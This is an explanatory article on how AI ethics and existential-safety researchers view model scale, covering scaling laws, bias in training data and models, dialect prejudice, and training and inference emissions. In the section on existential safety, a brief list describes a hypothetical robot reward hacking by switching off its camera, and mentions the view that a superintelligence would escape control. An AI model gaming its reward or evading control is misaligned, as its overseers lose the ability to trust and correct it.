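# Opposing views of model scale in AI ethics and existential-safety research, and their norms for review and release

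## The two research communities and what model scale means

AI ethics and AI existential safety are two fields of research on the harm AI can do. Ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and social harms of AI systems, and their main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Existential-safety researchers work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The subjects overlap, but Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field.

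The two fields disagree about the size of AI models. Many ethics researchers see size itself as a cause of harm, because bigger models need more electricity, more text than anyone can check, and more money than most institutions have. "Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this argument. Part of the existential-safety community, by contrast, believes that safety requires access to the largest models, because the worst dangers may appear only there. Some of its members therefore work at scaling labs, the companies that train models at or near the largest scale, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to study such models as a major reason for the company's existence.

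Both positions rest on a word, "scale", that covers three different quantities.

### Parameters, training data and training compute

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. This text is the training data, and researchers measure it in tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

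The third quantity, training compute, follows roughly from the other two. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and that calculating the adjustments takes about four more. So training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The paper's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and the full dataset had about 23 billion tokens, so one pass through the data took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Laws in California and New York now use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about half a million such passes, to identify frontier models.

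Training compute depends on the product of parameter count and dataset size (D), so very different models can require the same compute. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text needs the same number of operations. Complaints about size can therefore concern different quantities. The worry that nobody can read the training data is about D, and it applies equally to a small model trained on an enormous scrape of the web. Electricity use, another worry, follows compute much more closely than it follows parameter count or dataset size.

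### The 2020 scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as parameters, data or compute grow. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it after seeing the first three words. Averaging this value over every token in the test text gives the model's loss. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, 2.3 if it gave each a probability of one in ten, and zero if it predicted every token with certainty.

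Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, and his colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Where neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a simple curve:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Loss is proportional to N to the power −0.076, so ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with a billion parameters and 1.99 for one with ten billion, which is larger than any model the team had trained. This drop in loss means that the typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 9% to about 14%.

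That gain looks small for so many more parameters, and the next tenfold increase helps less because it takes 16% off a smaller loss. Halving the loss this way would take roughly nine thousand times the parameters. The result was influential because the pattern was so regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending across six orders of magnitude in model size, and the network's proportions, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered. A company could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to build it. According to Anthropic, whose founders include several members of the team, these results helped justify training GPT-3, which has over 173 billion parameters.

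The paper offered no theory to explain the curves, so it gave no way to tell when to trust them. It also left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Many existential-safety researchers fear abilities that nobody forecast, so the law's predictability only partly reassures them.

The paper's advice on allocating training compute was later revised. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters, so that ten times the compute would mean about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the building of GPT-3 and other large models to that advice. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found instead that parameters and data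 should grow in about equal proportion. Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) reconciles the two sets of results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model too small for its data cannot represent what further text would teach it, while one too large has parameters that never get enough training. The correction made smaller models look better, but it also gave labs a reason to collect far more text, contrary to what critics of web-scale datasets wanted.

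### Loss, size and ability in 2026

For several years, outsiders knew little about how loss was changing inside the scaling labs. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the cross-entropy loss, there called log-perplexity, of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

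The test used a small amount of text from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artifact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes this as possible but doubtful.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether size caused the drop. Raschka remarked that he would love to see loss plotted against training compute. Anthropic has disclosed a little more. In December Kaplan, now its chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A Chinese report on that post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), relates his view that better algorithms now contribute more to ability than growth in training compute does. Most of the Claude models that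 Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that the very strongest models were among the exceptions. Compute still matters a great deal in Kaplan's account, because labs use it for experiments and for producing synthetic data as well as for the final training run.

Loss is only a partial guide to ability because it describes a model after pretraining, the stage of learning to predict text. Labs then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and successful actions. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

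In 2020 it was reasonable to use "larger" and "more capable" almost interchangeably, but it no longer is. An argument that large datasets carry bias is not necessarily an argument against capable models, even though the two used to go together. Similarly, a limit on parameters or on the compute of a single training run offers less reassurance than before to someone who fears very capable systems.

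### Where ethics research comes from

Research on AI ethics grew out of the social sciences and studies of discrimination. Roytburg and Miller trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the study of how societies and technologies shape each other. The central question in AI ethics is who is harmed when an organization uses an automated system. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models. Accountability researchers ask which person or institution should answer for a harmful decision, and transparency researchers try to make decisions understandable to the people they affect.

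*Gender Shades* (2018), a much-cited early example by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found the most errors on darker-skinned women. Its evidence was a measured difference between groups of people, in products already on sale. Ethics researchers also use interviews, legal analysis and the history of institutions, since they tend to trace failures to causes outside the program as well as inside it. A hiring model may reproduce old inequalities even when it works exactly as designed. Retraining it might help, but so might regulation, or giving the affected people a say in whether the employer uses it at all. Some engineers find such advice hard to act on, because they can't tell from a call for justice what to change in a model's architecture or training.

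Most of these researchers work in university departments of law, sociology and information as well as computer science. Others work at nonprofit institutes, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, or on ethics teams at technology companies.

### Where existential-safety research comes from

Existential-safety research began with arguments about hypothetical machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI far more intelligent than people could be extremely good or extremely bad for them, so research on controlling it had to come first. His standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which consumes everything else to make them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who began working on the problem in the early 2000s, holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Much of the field's moral outlook,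 including the priority it gives to humanity's long-term survival, came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned these concerns into an engineering agenda. Its authors, several of them at Google and OpenAI, used the example of a cleaning robot to set out five problems:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because the vase was in its way.
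- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner cannot check every job, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out new ways to mop, it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Existential-safety researchers ask how people can keep control of a system whose abilities may exceed their own. They have less evidence to work with than ethics researchers, because the catastrophe they study has not happened and nobody can measure its effects. Instead, they reason about how a goal-directed system would behave and look for milder forms of the problem in present models, using benchmarks and red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. Roytburg and Miller report a criticism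 of this practice as "safetywashing", in which a good test score can stand in for a moral judgment that nobody has made. Experiments on smaller, less capable models may also miss a danger that arises only above some level of ability.

Many of these researchers work at scaling labs. Others work at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or at universities. This community has long had close ties to the science of scaling. Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems*, guided the 2020 work on scaling laws and now runs Anthropic.

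### Disagreement inside each community

Researchers within each community disagree. Some ethics researchers design statistical corrections for biased models, while others think a harmful system should not be deployed even if it is made fairer. Existential-safety researchers disagree about how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic treats the question as open, with possibilities ranging from existing techniques being nearly sufficient to no technique being able to work.

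Many existential-safety researchers oppose scaling, so the field should not be equated with support for it. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would be fatal, which implies that work toward one should stop. Even Anthropic accepts that in its most pessimistic scenario nobody should develop very advanced AI.

Late in 2026 the scaling labs began to discuss slowing down. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and stay at each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pachocki's company and Anthropic disagree about what to limit. Kaplan objected that a cap on loss alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss (0.876 versus 0.902), even though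 o3 scored higher on the benchmark index (149 versus 137).

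## How larger training datasets carry bias into models

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, objects to the size of training datasets as well as to the energy that training consumes. It argues that a huge scrape of the web does not represent humanity, that models learn the resulting bias, and that nobody can properly check a collection of that size.

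### Whose text reaches a training set

Bender and colleagues argue that even billions of web pages need not include everyone's point of view, because each stage of collecting the pages favors people who already dominate public discussion.

Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of the text on the web. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Those figures describe the people who chose the links, and only indirectly the people who wrote the pages. Wikipedia is a more direct example because its contributors write the text. Surveys have found that between 8.8% and 15% of them are women or girls.

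Moderation then affects who keeps posting. An ethnographic study of Twitter documented several people who received death threats and had their accounts suspended, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. People who feel unwelcome on the large sites may set up their own forums and blogs. But crawlers, the programs that collect pages by following links, are less likely to find sites that few others link to. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination.

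Finally, dataset builders filter out pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep web pages that resembled Wikipedia, a collection of books or the Reddit-linked pages behind GPT-2, so the tastes of Reddit users shaped the new dataset as well. Google cleaned its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus by removing every page that contained any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words concern sex, and the filter probably removed a lot of pornography and some hate speech. But the list also includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the filter removed pages that gay people had written for one another. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters also remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major datasets.

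### Documentation debt and value-lock

Dataset size matters most directly to the paper's point about documentation. Documentation debt means having a dataset too large to document after the fact. GPT-3's training text was 570 gigabytes, very roughly 100 billion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than three thousand working years to finish it. Documenting a dataset requires knowing where the text came from and what the filters removed, though not reading every page. Bender and colleagues argue that without that knowledge, researchers cannot trace a model's faults to their source, and the people it harms have no recourse.

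"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" proposes that developers set a budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as they can document within it. They would also choose what to include, seeking out text from communities that the web underrepresents, instead of collecting everything and then trying to remove the worst. Few of today's large models could have been built under this rule, and the Chinchilla result implies that a model trained on far less text would predict text less well.

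The paper also warns of value-lock, in which a model keeps repeating the attitudes of the period its text came from. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and they updated articles on earlier cases. A model trained beforehand would have learned only the older coverage. In 2021 the authors doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. That part of the argument is weaker now that labs release new models several times a year. But more frequent training doesn't help a model reflect a movement that the press ignored and that left little text to learn from.

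The evidence so far doesn't show that scale makes bias worse, since a small sample of Reddit links is as skewed as a large one. People tend to merge three different claims against scale. The first is that larger datasets contain more harmful content, which researchers can check by sampling the text. The second is that training on more data makes a model more biased. Testing this requires models of the same design trained on datasets of different sizes. The third is that a model with more parameters is more biased than a smaller one trained on the same data.

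### Harmful content in larger datasets

Companies keep most of their datasets secret, so researchers have tested the claim about harmful content on LAION, a family of public datasets that pair images with captions from the web. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, compared LAION-400M, which has 400 million pairs, with LAION-2B-en, which has 2.32 billion. They drew 16 million captions at random from the two datasets and ran them through Pysentimiento, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, targeted at someone or aggressive. A caption failed if any of these probabilities exceeded one half. The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a rise of about 15%. (The paper's own figure of 12% compares the cautious ends of the two error ranges.)

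With samples this large, the difference in rates is very unlikely to be due to chance. If these rates hold across the full datasets, the smaller one contains about 1.2 million bad captions and the larger one about 8 million. Most of that increase comes from the larger dataset having more captions.

But LAion also loosened its filter for the larger dataset. It discarded poorly matched pairs using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and lowered the passing score from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and they also suspect that the bigger crawl drew on worse parts of the web. The hate detector makes mistakes too. It rated the slogan on a personalized T-shirt as probably targeted abuse. The audit is good evidence that the larger dataset was dirtier than the smaller one, but a comparison of only two datasets with different filter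 settings can't show how much of the difference size caused.

The audit also shows documentation debt in practice. It used a program to check a sample of about half of one percent of the larger dataset. Outsiders could not do even that for the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's original CLIP, because the company never published them.

### Bias in models trained on more data

The same team then looked for effects on models by comparing versions of one image model that all had 428 million parameters but differed in their training data. They tested each version on 597 standardized portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same gray T-shirt. For each portrait, the model had to choose among eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

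| Share of portraits | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| All faces labeled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labeled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labeled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

Meanwhile, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

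*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on 14 models and found that the result depended on model size. In the 428-million-parameter design, more data raised the rate of the "criminal" label by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In a design with about 150 million parameters, more data lowered the rate by 20 and 47 points, respectively. The follow-up also found that more data made the "human being" label more common, the reverse of the 2023 result. The increases in the larger design rest on very few training runs, because two of its three models are snapshots of a single run, taken one pass through the data apart.

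Large datasets look better in surveys of many models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. In one test, the model must say whether a celebrity is blond. Blond men are rare in the photographs, so a model that uses gender as a shortcut does badly on them. The researchers scored each model on the group it handled worst, and models with more training data tended to do better (a rank correlation of 0.57). On a harder test, in which models classified cars against misleading backgrounds, the correlation was 0.41. Filtering also made a large difference on the car test, where models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on their worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size.

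This finding is evidence against a general rule that more data means more bias. It does not overturn the LAION audits, because it concerns hair color and cars rather than whether a model labels a man a criminal. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a study of 131 CLIP-type models, likewise traces bias to the data a model learned from.

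*DataComp* (2023), a project on filtering image datasets, found that its models classified human faces as non-human at most 0.1% of the time in any group, and presents this as evidence of how much curation matters. But the models in the 2024 LAION follow-up also gave very low scores to the animal labels, and their problem was with the label "criminal". On one set of faces, a DataComp model still misclassified 20.7% of Black men as women.

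These mixed results could arise if more training data makes a model copy the attitudes in that data more faithfully, since whether that is an improvement depends on the attitudes. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this. It studied the snap judgments people make about character from faces, and found that the size of a CLIP model's dataset predicted how closely the structure of its judgments resembled that of human ones.

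### Bias in larger models trained on the same data

The most influential experiment on parameter count concerns dialect and appears in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") and one in standard American English. The model then completed a sentence about the writer, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" for the two dialects. They call the difference covert prejudice, because the prompt never mentions race. To measure overt prejudice, they asked about African Americans by name.

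Within three of the model families, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the models had the same design and training data and differed only in parameter count. Larger models predicted African American English more accurately and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice. The largest of these models had only about three billion parameters, but the full set of twelve models, which included GPT-4, showed the same gap between overt and covert attitudes. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English.

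A year earlier, an Anthropic team had reached a more hopeful conclusion from results that look similar at first. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with the same human feedback. Their main test, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), uses questions that the given facts cannot settle. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every definite answer follows the stereotype.

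The bias score stayed near zero in models of up to 22 billion parameters, then rose to about 0.20 as models grew larger. A request in the prompt for an answer free of stereotypes reduced the largest model's score by 43%. When the model also had to write out how it would avoid bias before answering, the reduction was 84%. These reductions grew with model size.

Telling a model to avoid bias can make it overcorrect. In a test about admitting students to a law school class, the largest model favored white applicants by 3 percentage points without instructions and Black applicants by 7 points with the full instructions. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that models begin to be able to correct themselves at 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024)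 goes further and finds that models are neither morally sensitive nor good at using outside feedback to correct themselves. Someone also has to know that bias is a risk before asking the model to avoid it, and a recruiter who pastes in two cover letters may not think of dialect.

### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

All of those models are now old, but recent work has mostly confirmed the finding on dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse). Each model read one passage in standard German and one in a dialect such as Bavarian, then made recommendations about the two writers, such as which should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. The larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons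 that showed a significant difference. When matching adjectives to the writers, the larger model was more biased in 18 of 20.

Deliberately garbled standard German produced a weaker effect than dialect on nearly every trait, so apparent errors alone don't explain the dialect effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the only proprietary model in the study, scored 0.91 out of 1 on the job decisions.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same split between explicit and implicit bias on a wider set of stereotypes. At 405 billion parameters, explicit bias had nearly vanished (a score of 0.03), while implicit bias had risen to about 0.72.

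Other measurements show no steady trend with model size. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) rewrites the BBQ questions so that cues suggest a person's group without naming it. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest bias score among the open-weight models, at 0.39, but Phi-4-mini scored higher (0.28) than the larger Mistral 7B (0.23). Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini were less stereotyped than the open-weight models, although they still often picked an answer when they should have declined to.

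Bias results also depend on whether a model is asked to compare groups or consider each one alone. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) calculated the correlation between parameter count and bias in 15 combinations of benchmark and social category. Nine of the 15 correlations were significant when models compared groups directly, but only one was when they considered each group in isolation. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, likewise found much stronger bias against African American English when a model rated two tweets together, as it would in ranking job applicants, than when it rated them separately.

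Some bias tests may measure little of what a model has learned. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a model with a billion parameters scored 0.436 on a common stereotype test before training, when its parameters were still random, and 0.446 after 512 training steps. An untrained model has learned no stereotypes, so much of that score must come from the test itself.

The evidence linking parameter count to bias is strongest for covert bias, especially about dialect, in comparisons of models from the same family. Across families, other differences often matter more than size.

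### Post-training and filtering against size

The main reply to the ethics researchers is based on those other differences. Its proponents argue that size is the wrong target because developers now determine a model's behavior mostly through their choice of data and through post-training (reinforcement learning and any other training after pretraining).

Good evidence for this comes from the same study of comparison and bias, in which researchers told models to answer at random so that any remaining pattern would reveal a preference. On one stereotype benchmark, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) had a bias score of 34.7%, while the 2026 models Qwen 3.5 (27 billion) and Qwen 3.6 (35 billion) scored −1.6% and −5.2%. OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters scored 2.8%, compared with 62.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Bias fell sharply between Qwen models of similar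 size, and the biggest model was among the least biased. Ganguli and colleagues had also found that more training on human feedback lowered bias scores on BBQ.

Ethics researchers answer that such training mainly changes what a model says openly. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favorability of the adjectives the model gave for them rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When only dialect identified the speaker, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) compares this to people who sincerely reject prejudice and still act on it. The Qwen figures do not resolve the disagreement, because they come from standard benchmarks that mostly name the groups involved, and both sides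 agree that training can reduce the bias a model shows when groups are named.

The newest evidence on covert bias favors the ethics researchers. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open-weight models, some with post-training and some without, on 260 sentences in four varieties of English. The models had to describe a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English. The results for the Nigerian versions are less certain because a language model wrote them, though two native speakers checked them. The study also measured probabilities rather than decisions, and a bias that never affects an answer would do little harm. However, the German experiments found much the same bias in models' recommendations.

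Targeted training helps somewhat. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to rate both tweets in a pair the same. This narrowed the gap on traits such as intelligence and politeness when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it saw the two side by side. Post-training can also add bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research that found that reward models, the programs that score answers during this stage, often give lower scores to text in African American English. *StereoTales* (2026) found harmful stereotypes in models' free writing across models and providers, even though the same generation of models scores almost perfectly on traditional fairness tests.

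Defenders of large models are right that a model's size does not determine how biased it is, and a rule limiting parameters would be a poor way to reduce bias. But the remedies they favor work best on biases that developers already test for. This supports a central point of "Stochastic Parrots", which warned in 2021 that an audit can find only the kinds of bias its designers thought to look for.

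### The claim that models manipulate only form

Bender and colleagues also argue that language models are the "stochastic parrots" of their paper's title, systems that string words together according to probability, with no reference to what they mean. They say that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained on text has access only to the form. They conclude that the model does not understand language, and that high scores on tests of understanding come from superficial cues. They cite experiments in which models did much worse after researchers removed such cues from the questions.

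This has failed as a prediction about ability. Language models in 2026 carry out long software projects and prove theorems that had been open for decades, with computers checking the proofs. The models could not have produced these proofs by picking up cues in the wording of a question, because nobody had written the proofs before. The premise that models train only on text has also weakened. Many now learn from images, and in reinforcement learning they also learn from results, such as whether a program they wrote runs.

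The philosophical claim could still be true. If understanding requires a speaker who intends to communicate, test scores cannot establish that a model understands. But in that form the claim no longer implies any limit on what models can do, and it was useful as advice about where to direct research because it implied such limits.

The argument about data doesn't depend on whether models understand language, because a model can learn prejudice from its training text either way. The dialect experiments in Hofmann's study suggest that better comprehension doesn't prevent prejudice, since the larger models were better at predicting African American English and also more prejudiced against the people who speak it.

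## How scale drives energy use and emissions

In "Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues discussed environmental impact before their objections to training data. They assumed that the impact grows with model size, which can be checked with simple arithmetic.

### Calculating the footprint of a training run

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give two formulas:

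Energy (kWh) = hours × number of chips × average watts per chip × PUE ÷ 1,000

Emissions (tonnes of CO₂e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg of CO₂e per kWh) ÷ 1,000

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.10 means cooling and other overhead add 10% to the computers' electricity use. Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e) combines carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases into one figure, weighting each gas by its warming effect.

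Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Each Nvidia V100 chip performed 24.6 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of its theoretical peak, so 10,000 chips would have needed 14.8 days (355 hours). At 330 watts per chip and a data center PUE of 1.10, they would have used about 1.29 million kWh (the paper's figure is 1,287 MWh). At 0.429 kg of CO₂e per kWh, that is 552 tonnes, roughly what a passenger jet emits in three round trips between San Francisco and New York.

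OpenAI supplied the chips' speed and power and the data center's overhead. The number of chips is a guess based on an Nvidia press release, but it doesn't affect the result, because half as many chips would have run for twice as long. The carbon intensity is the weakest input, because it is the US average rather than the figure for the Microsoft data center that hosted the run. At Google's Iowa data center, where the figure was 0.080 after subtracting purchases of clean power, the same run would have produced about 103 tonnes.

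Parameter count is a poor guide to training energy. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but training it took 179 MWh, a seventh as much as GPT-3. Switch Transformer is a sparse model, which uses a small fraction of its parameters for each token, while GPT-3 uses all of them. Training Google's chatbot Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters, took 232 MWh, more than Switch Transformer. Training compute is a better guide, but the table of large models in "Stochastic Parrots" lists only parameters and dataset size.

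### The 284-tonne estimate

The best-known number in this debate is an emissions estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of variants of a network to find a good design. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the Google search that produced the Evolved Transformer, a translation model, emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂e, about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime. By the same method, the paper estimated that training one ordinary large Transformer emitted 192 pounds.

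Bender and colleagues repeated the 284-tonne figure in 2021 and compared it with the 5 tonnes an average person is responsible for in a year. Their wording implies that Strubell's team ran the search, but the team worked from Google's published description. The popular press misreported the search figure as the emissions from training a single model.

A month after "Stochastic Parrots" appeared, Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a correction to Strubell and colleagues' estimate of the search's emissions. Strubell and colleagues had taken the length of the search, 979 million training steps, from Google's description and converted it to hours using the time the large Transformer takes per step on eight Nvidia P100 chips. But the search tested designs on a smaller model, which needed 2.3 times less computation per step, and it processed an eighth as much text in each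 step, so one chip could do the work of eight. These differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Correcting for them lowers it to 15.2 tonnes, still assuming P100 chips in an average data center.

The rest of the correction concerns where the search ran. Google's own TPU chips used 3.3 times less energy than P100s, and the PUE was 1.10 instead of 1.58, but the local grid was slightly dirtier than the US average. The final figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the original.

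Strubell and colleagues could hardly have calculated that figure from outside Google. Their table estimates 32,623 hours on a single TPU, almost exactly the number Google later used, but they left the emissions blank because they could find no public information on how much power the chip drew. Patterson's team, which included the search's designers, concluded that developers should measure and publish their own energy use.

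The correction invalidated the example but weakened the concern behind it much less. By the Google team's own calculation, training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice the disputed 284 tonnes. The final training run also accounts for only part of the energy used to develop a model. Strubell and colleagues found in the logs for one of their own language-processing models that developing it took 4,789 training jobs and about 240,000 hours of chip time, compared with 120 hours for training a single model.

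Emissions from training the largest models have risen, though some researchers expected efficiency gains to reduce them. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), a forecast led by Google, calculated that good choices of model, chip and data center had cut emissions for the same task 65-fold within two years. But labs went on to train models that used far more energy. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 310 GWh to train, about 240 times as much as GPT-3, and that gas-fired power in Memphis brought its emissions to 154,000 tonnes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes for the same model. These outside estimates are still rough, but even the lower one is more than 130 times the figure for GPT-3.

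*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) likewise finds that efforts to cut carbon have failed to curb the impact of training. It also considers chip manufacturing, which the two formulas leave out. Replacing chips often saves electricity in the data center, but making the new ones causes more emissions and uses more metal.

### From training to serving

A lab trains a model once and may then use it to answer billions of requests. Patterson and colleagues cited estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that answering requests, known as inference, made up 80 to 90% of machine-learning work. If training takes 10 units of energy and inference takes 90, a developer who doubles the training energy to cut inference energy by 20% uses 92 units instead of 100. Bender and colleagues accepted that a model that took a lot of energy to train could be the better choice if it needed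 less energy in use. A cap on training compute could therefore raise total energy use if it stopped developers from training small models for longer so that they use less energy to run.

Outside estimates of the energy used per request have differed by a factor of ten or more. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), but he did not explain what that figure included. Mistral and Google published fuller accounts that summer.

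Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) measured the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini app. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle backup machines 0.02 Wh, and data-center overhead 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centers, would have given 0.10 Wh.

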